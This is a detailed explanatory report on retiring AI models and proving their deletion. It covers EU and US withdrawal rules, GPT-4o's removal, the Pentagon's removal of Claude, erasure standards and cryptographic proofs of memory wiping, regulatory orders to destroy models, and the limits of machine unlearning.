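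Article 20 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to act immediately if they have reason to believe that a system breaks the Act. They must make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

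The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first open a "structured dialogue" and make binding any commitments the provider offers. A provider that doesn't comply with a request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's general-purpose duties, so providers will retire some older models before the duties apply to them.

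### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu without advance notice. Existing conversations switched to GPT-5. Software could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but people could no longer talk to it in the app. Many of them protested, some because they had come to treat the model as a companion. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4o would return for paying subscribers, and it was back within a week. Altman also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

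Subscribers who selected GPT-4o after that did not always get it, because in September 2025 OpenAI began sending some messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. ChatGPT would say which model was answering if a user asked, but the menu still showed the one the user had selected.

OpenAI announced the second removal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. Users got some notice this time, but fifteen days is hardly "plenty". Business customers could use GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and it stayed available through the API for longer. OpenAI justified the removal by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but the protests of August 2025 had been about how much some people relied on it. An impact analysis of the kind Australia requires would have to cover both the number of users and how much they relied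 on the model.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, now calling itself the Department of War, removed Claude, a model that was still on sale and that many of its staff wanted to keep. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude since 2024 and, from March 2025, Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

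On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. His department later narrowed the contractor ban to work on defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The deadline for removing the technology changed several times.

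| Date of order (2026) | Issued by | Removal due |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth | 27 August |
| 6 March | Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies | 29 September |
| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory, to its contractors | 1 September |

Davies's March memo covered all the department's systems and networks, as CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported. Systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence had priority. Units could seek an exemption only for critical work with no viable alternative, and had to submit a plan for managing the risk. The April memo was almost identical but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

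Contractors had to certify compliance within 180 days, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*. The Air Force laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems and report it through an online form by 1 August, a month before the laboratory's removal date. Holland & Knight's *Anthropic, Supply Chain Risk and the Future of AI in Federal Contracting* (2026) warns that an incorrect certification can bring liability under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government.

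The threat of a penalty gives contractors a reason to be honest, but it doesn't help them find out what is inside software they bought. One supplier's application may use Claude through another supplier without showing this to the end user. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that most vendors would find it "really hard" to certify that Anthropic was gone from their whole supply chain.

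The scope of removal was also hard to define. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that Maven, the Palantir platform the Pentagon uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Switching Maven to another model would not remove those prompts and workflows.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing the model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining its users takes much longer. Approval can take longer still, and one contractor executive told Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times the original deadline. Some staff went back to doing Claude's work by hand in Excel, while others were preparing to return to Claude because they expected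 the dispute to end.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department had nearly finished moving its classified systems off Anthropic. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". In the same BBC report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people said that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. The 29 September deadline fell in that week, so the department may have met it, missed it by a few days or granted exemptions.

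Anthropic could not have settled the question. The California court found that the company cannot directly see how the department uses Claude or access the risk scores that Claude Gov records for prompts. The partners that host the model are probably better placed to know, since their systems handle the requests.

Anthropic sued over the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for the company on 27 August. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it due process and had no reasonable basis for the designation under the first statute.

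The challenge under the second statute, which covers supply-chain security in federal purchasing, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* explains that the department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and defence contract work, while the California ruling against the broader restrictions stands.

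On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Even if Anthropic wins, the department would not have to bring Claude back, because Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose its AI suppliers.

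## Erasing weights and proving the erasure

After all access to a retired model has been cut off, the weights are still on the operator's disks and backup tapes, and perhaps in the memory of a server that nobody has restarted. Ordinary deletion often removes only the computer's record of where a file is, and the contents stay until something overwrites them. Well-established methods can erase storage properly, but they suit owners who want their data gone, and they prove much less to a verifier who suspects the owner of wanting to keep it.

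### Overwriting, destroying keys and destroying disks

In the United States the usual reference is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88). NIST published the current revision in September 2025, replacing one from 2014. The public draft, released that July, defines sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort" (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). An operator therefore has to decide whom it is guarding against, since a method that stops the buyer of a second-hand drive from recovering data may not stop a state laboratory. The draft describes three groups of sanitisation methods.

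| Method | What the operator does | Whom it should stop | The medium afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites all the storage a user can reach, or resets the device | Someone using the device's normal interface | Usable |
| Purge | Runs the drive's own erase commands, destroys the encryption key or demagnetises the medium | A well-equipped laboratory | Often usable |
| Destroy | Melts, burns, disintegrates, pulverises or shreds the medium | A well-equipped laboratory | Unusable |

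Operators used to overwrite hard drives many times, in some cases 39 times. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it adds very little protection, and recommend purging or destroying the drive instead.

Overwriting is less reliable on flash memory, the technology in solid-state drives. A flash drive has more cells than the computer can access at once, and it spreads data across all of them so they wear evenly. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity, but the user can access only 900. Software that overwrites everything it can reach may miss the other 124 gigabytes, enough for eight copies of a seven-billion-parameter model. Any weights left there are more likely to be fragments than whole files, but the operator can't check for them through the normal interface.

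Many drives have built-in commands that erase the hidden cells too. An operator who uses them must trust that the manufacturer implemented them properly, and NIST lists this kind of trust among the subjects it added in the final revision. The revision mostly refers operators to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, for instructions on particular devices.

Physically destroying a drive removes the need to trust its software, but it has become harder to do well. As drives store data more densely, smaller fragments can hold readable data. The draft therefore says to avoid shredding and pulverising for all but the least sensitive data. It also warns that shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable.

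Key destruction, which NIST calls cryptographic erase, is the quickest method. The operator erases the key to the encrypted weights and leaves the unreadable files in place. This usually takes a fraction of a second, whatever the size of the model. It may also be the only option in cloud storage, where the customer can't access the physical drives. But it works only if the operator encrypted the weights before storing them and erases every copy of the key, including any in backups or held by a third party.

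These conditions are hard to meet for AI models. A server normally has to decrypt the weights before it can run them, so each machine that served the model has held a readable copy in memory and may have saved one to a local disk. Destroying the key does not erase those copies. The encrypted files also remain, and as Coiteux-Roy and Wolf point out in *Proving Erasure* (2019), an adversary can store encrypted data until someone finds a way to break the encryption.

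Retired models often share drives with models still in use, so the operator may want to erase only part of a drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer erasing the whole device, because data can spill into areas the user doesn't know about and the built-in commands usually work on the entire drive. Partial erasure is easier if the operator encrypts each model under its own key from the start, because it can later destroy one key without affecting the other models.

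### What a certificate of destruction attests

After erasing a drive, the operator normally fills in a certificate. The draft's version records the drive's manufacturer, model, serial number, media type and source. It also lists the erasure method and technique, the tool and its version, the method used to check the result, and the drive's next destination. The person responsible for the checks signs it and gives their name, position and contact details, along with the date and place.

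None of these fields describes the files on the drive, so a certificate is evidence about a model only if an inventory shows that the model was on the drive with that serial number. The draft makes information about backups optional, although for weights this may be the most useful entry on the form.

"Verification" on a certificate can also mean less than a reader might assume. In the draft, verifying means checking that the technique finished successfully, for example by reading the tool's status report and looking for errors. Unless the organisation requires it, nobody has to sample the drive's contents afterwards. In a separate step, validation, someone decides whether the technique was good enough for the data. If an operator ran a demagnetising machine on a solid-state drive without any error, verification would succeed, but validation should fail because flash memory isn't magnetic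 and the data would probably survive.

Someone who accepts a certificate is therefore trusting that the signatory is honest and competent, that the tool reported its results accurately, that the drive carried out the commands it received, and that the operator's list of drives was complete. Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge that if an organisation tracks its media only at the point of destruction, its records will show that it sanitised particular items but not whether it is sanitising everything it should.

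A certificate is still useful to a customer or a court because it names a person they can question and perhaps penalise. But a rival state would need a test that doesn't depend on the signatory or the machine.

### Filling the memory

A proof of secure erasure requires no trust in the device. The verifier makes the device fill its memory with data the verifier knows, then checks that the data is there. If a machine has 100 gigabytes of memory and is holding 100 gigabytes of the verifier's random numbers, it has no room for a model. It can't make room by compressing the numbers, because they are random.

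The idea comes from work on cheap devices such as sensors, whose owners wanted to remove malware without trusting devices it might control. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described the first such protocol in 2010. Husain, Ko and colleagues showed in *Almost Universal Hash Families are also Storage Enforcing* (2012) that it could work with simpler calculations, but they assumed the device had no network access to outside storage. Otherwise a cheating device could send the random numbers to another computer and fetch them when the verifier asked. In practice, verifiers had to jam the device's signals or put it in a metal enclosure.

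Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replaced this isolation with a time limit. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The device fills its memory with data that the verifier has specified.
2. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations, one at a time, and times each answer.
3. The verifier accepts the proof only if every answer is correct and arrived within the limit.

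The time limit has to be long enough to read a value from memory and send it back, but too short to fetch the value from anywhere else. The memory locations being checked have to be unpredictable, or a cheater could store only the values it expected to need.

The verifier can send all the data itself, but this is slow for large machines. A rack of AI servers may have 500 terabytes to fill, which would take nearly three hours over a 400-gigabit link. Alternatively, the verifier can send a short random seed and have the device generate the data from it. A cheater could then keep the seed, leave the retired model in memory and calculate each answer when the verifier asks for it. The calculation therefore has to be too slow to repeat within the time limit.

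### The label rule and the security condition

Bursuc and colleagues achieve this with a graph, a set of numbered points called nodes with one-way links between them. The links never form a loop. Each node has a label, which is a block of data that can go into memory, and the device calculates it by this rule:

L(n) = H(n, labels of n's parents)

Here n is the number of the node, L(n) is its label and H is a hash function chosen for the session. The parents of n are the nodes with links leading into it. A node with no parents has the label H(n). Because H takes the parents' labels as inputs, the device can't calculate a node's label until it has calculated the labels of all the nodes leading to it.

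Some graphs are insecure. In a simple chain, each node's only parent is the node before it. A cheater could keep every thousandth label and free 99.9 percent of the memory. When the verifier asked for a missing label, the cheater would recompute it from the nearest earlier label still in memory, which would take at most 999 hashes. A processor that computes 40 million hashes a second could do that in 25 microseconds.

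Bursuc and colleagues designed graphs in which this trick fails. If a cheater keeps fewer labels than it should, then at least as many labels as it is short will each take a long run of hashes to recompute, whichever ones it chose to keep. Each hash in the run needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The proof is secure if

q < γ

where q is the largest number of hashes a cheater can compute before the time limit, and γ (gamma) is the smallest number needed to recompute one of these missing labels.

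Some labels are easy to recompute. The first node's label, for instance, takes a single hash. The device has to calculate the easy labels to reach the harder ones, and on a large machine they account for nearly all the work, but it overwrites them and stores only the hard ones. The graphs also let the device write each new label over data it no longer needs, so the calculation takes very little extra memory. Some memory always remains unerased because it holds the program doing the erasing.

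### Amodo Design's experiment

Bursuc and colleagues simulated the erasure of 32 kilobytes on a desktop computer, which took a quarter of a second. An AI server has millions of times as much memory. In 2026 the engineering company Amodo Design tried the method on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, and samdorey's *Memory Wipes* reports the results.

Amodo began with a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer. The main difficulty was the operating system, which controls where programs put their data, can move it to disk without warning and may shut down a program that takes too much memory. So the company built the erasing program into the core of a stripped-down version of Linux. If the program misjudged which memory was safe to erase, it could crash the whole machine. A working version wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the computer's 2 gigabytes of memory, along with an attached drive.

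The H200 server's main processor could compute 40.9 million hashes a second. samdorey first calculates how long it would take to fill 130 GiB (a GiB, or gibibyte, is about 1.07 gigabytes) of memory using a single graph. That much memory holds about 4.4 billion 32-byte labels. Because of the scaffolding, the processor would have to compute 9.1 trillion hashes, or roughly 2,084 for every label it keeps, which would take about 61 hours.

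Much smaller graphs are secure too, as long as γ stays above q. Amodo assumed a time limit of 1 millisecond, which gives

q = 40,900,000 hashes per second × 0.001 seconds = 40,900 hashes

In these graphs γ is always a power of two, so Amodo set it to 65,536, the smallest power of two above 40,900. A graph with this γ produces 65,536 usable labels, enough to fill 2 MiB, so the 130 GiB divides into about 66,500 chunks, each with its own graph. Smaller graphs need less scaffolding per label, which cuts the total work to about a quarter. The processor can also work on 32 chunks at once.

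samdorey estimates from these tests that wiping all the working memory in one tray of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, would take about 43 minutes (2,565 seconds). Amodo has not timed a wipe on a GB200. The estimate comes from a corrected version of Amodo's first published results, which were wrong because the calculation left out part of the requirement to store only labels that are hard to recompute.

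The security margin in these settings is thin because γ is only 1.6 times q. A cheater whose hardware computed hashes 60 percent faster than Amodo's processor could recreate a missing label in time. Amodo guards against one form of this by using different hash functions for the main processor and the graphics chips, so that neither can quickly recompute the other's labels. A verifier who feared a hidden custom chip would want a bigger margin, and the simplest way to get one is to shorten the time limit. According to samdorey, 1 millisecond is a safe overestimate, because memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds and data-centre networks add only microseconds. With a limit of 100 microseconds, the same processor could compute 4,090 hashes, and γ would be 16 times q.

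### How many locations to check

A cheater who has kept 94 percent of the labels has roughly a 94 percent chance of answering one random question correctly. The chance of answering all r questions correctly is 0.94^r, which falls quickly as r grows. In an example from Bursuc and colleagues, malware occupies 6 kilobytes of a 100-kilobyte device, and 112 questions reduce its chance of escaping detection to one in a thousand.

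The same formula applies to an AI server. A seven-billion-parameter model of 15 gigabytes would take up almost 11 percent of a 130 GiB memory, so 61 questions would give the same confidence that the model wasn't there. To detect 1 GiB of hidden data, the verifier would need about 900. At a millisecond each, the questions would take less than a second. Computing the correct answers takes the verifier longer, but it can do this in advance and only has to build the graphs it intends to ask about.

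These numbers depend on the assumption that the cheater never guesses, either in its calculations or in its answers. Bursuc and colleagues also proved a result without this assumption, but it is much weaker for large memories. With Amodo's figures, it gives no guarantee against a cheater who hides less than about 18 percent of the memory, or 24 GiB out of 130, which is more than enough for the seven-billion-parameter model. Bursuc and colleagues consider a cheater who never guesses plausible and say that future work should close the gap between the two results. Until then, a treaty verifier could not treat the smaller numbers of questions as proven.

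### Disks

The 43-minute estimate leaves out disks, which are much slower to fill. Amodo tested a 1-terabyte solid-state drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The drive reached that speed at first, but after about 12 GiB it slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB a second. Drives of this kind use a small part of their capacity as a fast cache and slow down once it is full. Filling the drive took about 1 hour and 35 minutes. Based on this test, samdorey estimates that filling a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours.

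Writing to several drives at once might shorten this, and Amodo plans to test it. It is also considering wiping only part of a system at a time, and data centres that keep storage apart from the computing trays.

For a retired model, the disks matter more than the working memory. Working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so an inspector on site could clear most of it by unplugging the server, but the weights on the disks would survive. If the operator doesn't need the disks again, it may be simpler to remove and melt them while the verifier watches. A verifier who tests the disks of a running machine also has to test the working memory, because a cheater could keep the weights there while the test fills the disks.

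Flash drives also have the hidden capacity described earlier. A proof of secure erasure fills only the storage that the computer can address, so it may leave old data in the spare cells. Bursuc and colleagues distinguish their protocol from tools that protect against laboratory recovery. Passing the test shows that the device has filled its declared memory, but someone might still recover traces of the old data.

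### What fits in the memory that remains

Amodo aims to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, for a minimal operating system and hardware drivers. It hasn't yet worked out how small the graphics chips' drivers can be. Whether 1 GiB is small enough depends on the model's size. The table gives the approximate size of the weights at 16 bits per parameter, a common format, and after compression to 4 bits.

| Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Fits in 1 GiB? |
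|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1 GB | 0.25 GB | Yes |
| 2 billion | 4 GB | 1 GB | Only if compressed |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | No |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | No |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | No |

Someone could hide a small model, but not a large one, on a single machine that met the target. The test therefore suits an agreement about the most capable systems better than one that also covers small specialised models.

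Unwiped memory adds up across a cluster. If 100 trays each kept 1 GiB, they would have 107 gigabytes in total, enough for a cheater to store a compressed 70-billion-parameter model in pieces. A verifier would need to limit the unwiped memory across the whole cluster or inspect its contents. Because an encryption key is typically only 32 bytes long, a machine that passed the test could still hold the key to an encrypted copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

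### Why everything has to be wiped at once

Suppose a server has two drives and the verifier tests them one after the other. The operator copies the weights from the first drive to the second and fills the first with labels. After the first drive passes, the operator copies the weights back and fills the second. Both drives pass, and the server still has the model.

To prevent this, the verifier has to make the device fill all its memory and disks before asking any questions, and then pick locations from all of them at random. Machines that can send data to each other have to be treated as one device. samdorey notes that a verifier may not be able to see the traffic between trays, so wiping one tray at a time proves little. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo hasn't yet found a way to wipe it.

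The time limit is meant to stop a machine outside the test from helping, but 1 millisecond is too long. A label can cross a data centre in microseconds, so a computer in another room could supply it in time. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signal could in principle go there and back from a site almost 100 kilometres away. The verifier needs to set a much shorter limit or disconnect the outside cables during the test.

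Wiping everything at once could take a cluster with large disks out of service for more than a day, including machines that run other models. The test also erases those models and any customer data, since it works only if nothing else remains. The operator then has to reload what it needs from storage that wasn't part of the test, and the retired model could be copied back in the same transfer. A verifier would have to check the incoming files as well, possibly by comparing their hashes with an agreed list. A company that retires one model among dozens would probably find a full wipe excessive. It is more practical when an operator is closing a whole cluster or handing the machines to someone else.

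### Devices outside the test

The verifier also has to know how much memory the device has. If an operator declares 15 terabytes but installs 16, it can fill the declared 15, answer every question correctly and keep the weights on the remaining one. Someone has to open the machine and count the drives and memory chips, or watch the site closely enough to know that nobody has added any. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system for rival states that includes memory wiping, but only alongside physical inspection and continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre.

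Even a perfect test shows only that one device is empty, so it can't rule out a copy on a drive that left the building the day before. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf note that with ordinary data a server can't prove it kept no secret backup, because copying leaves no trace. They explore a quantum method in which the owner mixes trap bits into the data before handing it over, so that reading the data would probably disturb the trap bits and reveal the theft. The basic version can still leak a few bits undetected. It also requires the owner to encode the data in quantum states before the server receives it, so it can't help with weights that a company already holds as ordinary files.

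## Orders to destroy data and the models trained on it

Operators usually decide when to erase a model. Sometimes a regulator or court decides for them, most often because the operator trained the model on data it had no right to use. The regulator or court then has to choose whether to order the operator to delete only the data or the model as well.

### What remains after the data is deleted

Developers train a model in many small steps. At each step, a program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how wrong its answers are and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of research on governing machine learning, give the standard rule:

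w(t+1) = w(t) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here w(t) is the weights after t steps, L is the error on the current batch, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which that error changes as each weight changes, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. The examples affect the weights only through L. After the step, the program no longer needs the examples, so deleting the dataset leaves the weights unchanged. The developer can't simply reverse one step, because every later step depends on the weights that step produced.

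A model keeps the skill it learned after its training data is deleted. A face recognition model can still recognise faces, including those of people who were never in the deleted photos. A model may also keep some of the data itself. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe models that memorise details such as credit card numbers and can reveal them when completing a sentence. For this reason, *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* advises operators to protect an archived model as carefully as raw personal data unless they have vetted it for privacy.

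Regulators have mostly been concerned with the skill a model learns from the data, because that is what the company sells. According to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), earlier orders from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the data. Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared destroying a model to making a company give up money it had earned by deceiving customers. Lawyers call the destruction remedy "algorithmic disgorgement".

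### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The order covered any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from that data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Similar wording appears in the three orders below.

| Order | What had to go | Deadline | Proof |
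|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days | Sworn statement |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Face embeddings made without consent, and all models developed with users' biometric data | 90 days | Sworn statements |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Models developed with children's personal data | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Images from facial recognition, and any data or models derived from them | 45 days | Sworn statement |
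| Rite Aid, 2024 | The same material in the hands of third parties | 60 days to instruct them | Copies of the instructions and replies |

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and used some of its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to delete its face embeddings (lists of numbers computed from images of faces) unless the users had agreed to their creation. It also had to delete the models it had trained on customers' photos, even if those customers still had accounts and it could keep the photos themselves.

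The company had to confirm each deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, but had to describe what it was keeping and name the legal obligation. Once that obligation ended, the company had 30 days to delete the material and swear another statement. Listing the exceptions makes the statement more informative than a bare claim that everything was deleted.

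The order did not require an outside inspector to confirm any of this. Everalbum had to keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance and produce them within ten days if the FTC asked. FTC staff could also pose as customers or interview employees who agreed to talk. A false statement was therefore risky, but the order let the FTC decide whether to check.

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, ran Kurbo, a weight management app that children used. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a note by the law firm Wiley, quotes the same 90-day deadline and the same kind of sworn statement. According to the FTC, the companies also had to destroy personal information they collected without proper parental notice and consent, unless a parent had since agreed to let them keep it.

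The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in its shops, also covered copies held by others. Rite Aid had to identify every third party that had received the images or anything derived from them. It had to send each one the complaint and the order, tell it to delete the material and demand written confirmation. It then had ten days to forward each reply to the FTC, which could ask about any third party that hadn't answered. The deletion instruction did not extend to government bodies, so a police force that had received the images could keep them.

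Rite Aid's order provided for independent assessments, but the FTC describes these as assessments of the company's information security programme. The chief executive also had to certify compliance every year. Rite Aid was going through bankruptcy at the time, which weakens this sort of evidence because the people who know where the copies are may leave and the company may sell its equipment.

The FTC has been less keen on the remedy since then. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas that required no deletion, according to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026). Its $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data didn't require any either. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme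 measures", although all options remained available. The commission still orders companies to delete data. In June it told an education technology company to delete unnecessary records after a breach exposed the information of more than 10.1 million students, according to *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2026).

The dating site OkCupid gave photos and demographic data to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in 2014. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported that Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the data, including 3 million photos. Nine days later, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. Clarifai didn't respond when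 Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them, so outsiders have no list to check the claim against.

### Korea's order against Alipay

In January 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that predicted whether customers would have enough money to pay for purchases in Apple's App Store. The PIPC (2025) found that Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had sent Alipay information on its users three times in 2018 to help build the model, and then every day from June 2019 to May 2024 so that Alipay could calculate scores. None of the approximately 40 million people affected, including many with Android phones, had given proper consent.

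The PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and Apple 2.4 billion won. It did not fine Alipay and only ordered it to destroy the model, which the regulator said would address the root cause of the violations. The PIPC's announcement gives no deadline and doesn't explain how Alipay should prove that it has destroyed the model.

It would be harder to prove that the model was destroyed here than in the American cases. The order is addressed to Alipay's Singapore company, so a Korean inspector might need another government's help to visit its servers. Alipay also updated the model with the incoming data and may have saved many versions over five years. A sensible order would require Alipay to list any saved versions before destroying them.

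In IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min calls the case a precedent and notes that European data protection authorities have so far focused on the underlying data. Min also describes an April 2025 order that required the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to delete data it had sent abroad and undergo follow-up audits, so the Korean regulator can evidently demand more than a company's word that it has complied.

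Kakao Pay challenged its sanctions in the Seoul Administrative Court, which ruled against the company in June 2026, Edaily reported. An industry insider quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* said the company's lawyers were considering an appeal.

### The pirated books in Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest copyright settlement on record covered only the dataset. A group of authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books from the online collections Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them. The Authors Guild notes that the court counted the destruction as a benefit to the authors.

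The settlement does not require Anthropic to destroy any model. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a statement by one of the authors' law firms, Anthropic certified that it had not used the pirated material in any commercial model. That does not rule out use in research models, but under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) the authors release all claims over past training on the listed books, whatever kind of model was trained. The release includes claims for an injunction, which is how they would have sought a model's destruction. They keep any claims about what Anthropic's models produce and about the company's conduct after 25 August 2025.

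Anthropic must destroy the files within 30 days of final judgment and certify in writing that it has done so, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The agreement defines final judgment as the trial court's own judgment, and has a separate "effective date" that comes only after appeals finish. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, which would put the deadline at 19 August.

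However, any legal duty to preserve evidence overrides the duty to destroy, and such a duty might apply for at least two reasons. Copyright owners validly opted out for 1,802 of the roughly 482,000 listed works and can still sue Anthropic over them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) also reports several appeals against the settlement. If one succeeded, the original case could resume, and the files would be evidence in it. The pirated books could therefore remain on Anthropic's disks for years without breaching the agreement.

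The authors' lawyers were at least able to examine Anthropic's records before they settled. The court found that both sides were reasonably well informed about the facts after extensive discovery (the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over evidence). The lawyers can therefore compare the certificate with what they learned. That knowledge may also be why they accepted Anthropic's statement about its commercial models.

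### Machine unlearning

A developer may be able to remove the influence of particular data without destroying the whole model. This technique, called machine unlearning, aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, has said that companies should consider such techniques for personal data in trained models.

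The most reliable way to remove data's influence from a model is to delete the data and retrain the model from the beginning. For a large model, this can cost as much as the original training, and the developer must repeat it for each new removal request. A developer that plans ahead can reduce the cost by dividing its data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate small model on each and combining their answers. If a record must be deleted, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. But 20 small models may perform worse than one large one, and the method doesn't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

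Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead. The developer might train the model to give worse or different answers about the unwanted material, and train it on other material to preserve its general abilities. This takes much less computation than retraining, but it may suppress the information in the model's answers without removing it from the weights. In 2021, Chandrasekaran and colleagues called unlearning a "partial yet incomplete" response to the need to correct models after release.

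### How removal is tested

The simplest test is to ask the model about the deleted material. If it can no longer complete a passage it used to reproduce, the unlearning has had some effect. But a model that fails to answer one question may still answer a different question about the same subject.

A membership inference test checks for subtler traces. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples from their training data than on similar examples they haven't seen. The tester compares the model's error on the deleted records with its error on similar new ones, and the model passes if there is no difference. A stricter version compares the model with one retrained without the data. The retrained model is the best available reference, but a developer that can afford to retrain has little need for unlearning.

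All of these tests look for signs that the information is still there, so a pass may only mean that the tester looked in the wrong place. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. By the usual measures, the treated models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83 percent after a common form of compression that rounds the model's weights. The methods had changed the weights so little that rounding removed much of the difference between the treated model and the original. Companies often compress models before putting them into service, so a model could pass its test in the laboratory and still reveal the information in use.

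In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed that different datasets can lead to the same weights, so nobody can prove from the weights alone that a particular record played no part in training. They concluded that an auditor can check only whether the developer followed a certain procedure, and only if that procedure was designed for outside scrutiny. In practice, the auditor would want to watch the retraining or inspect records made during it.

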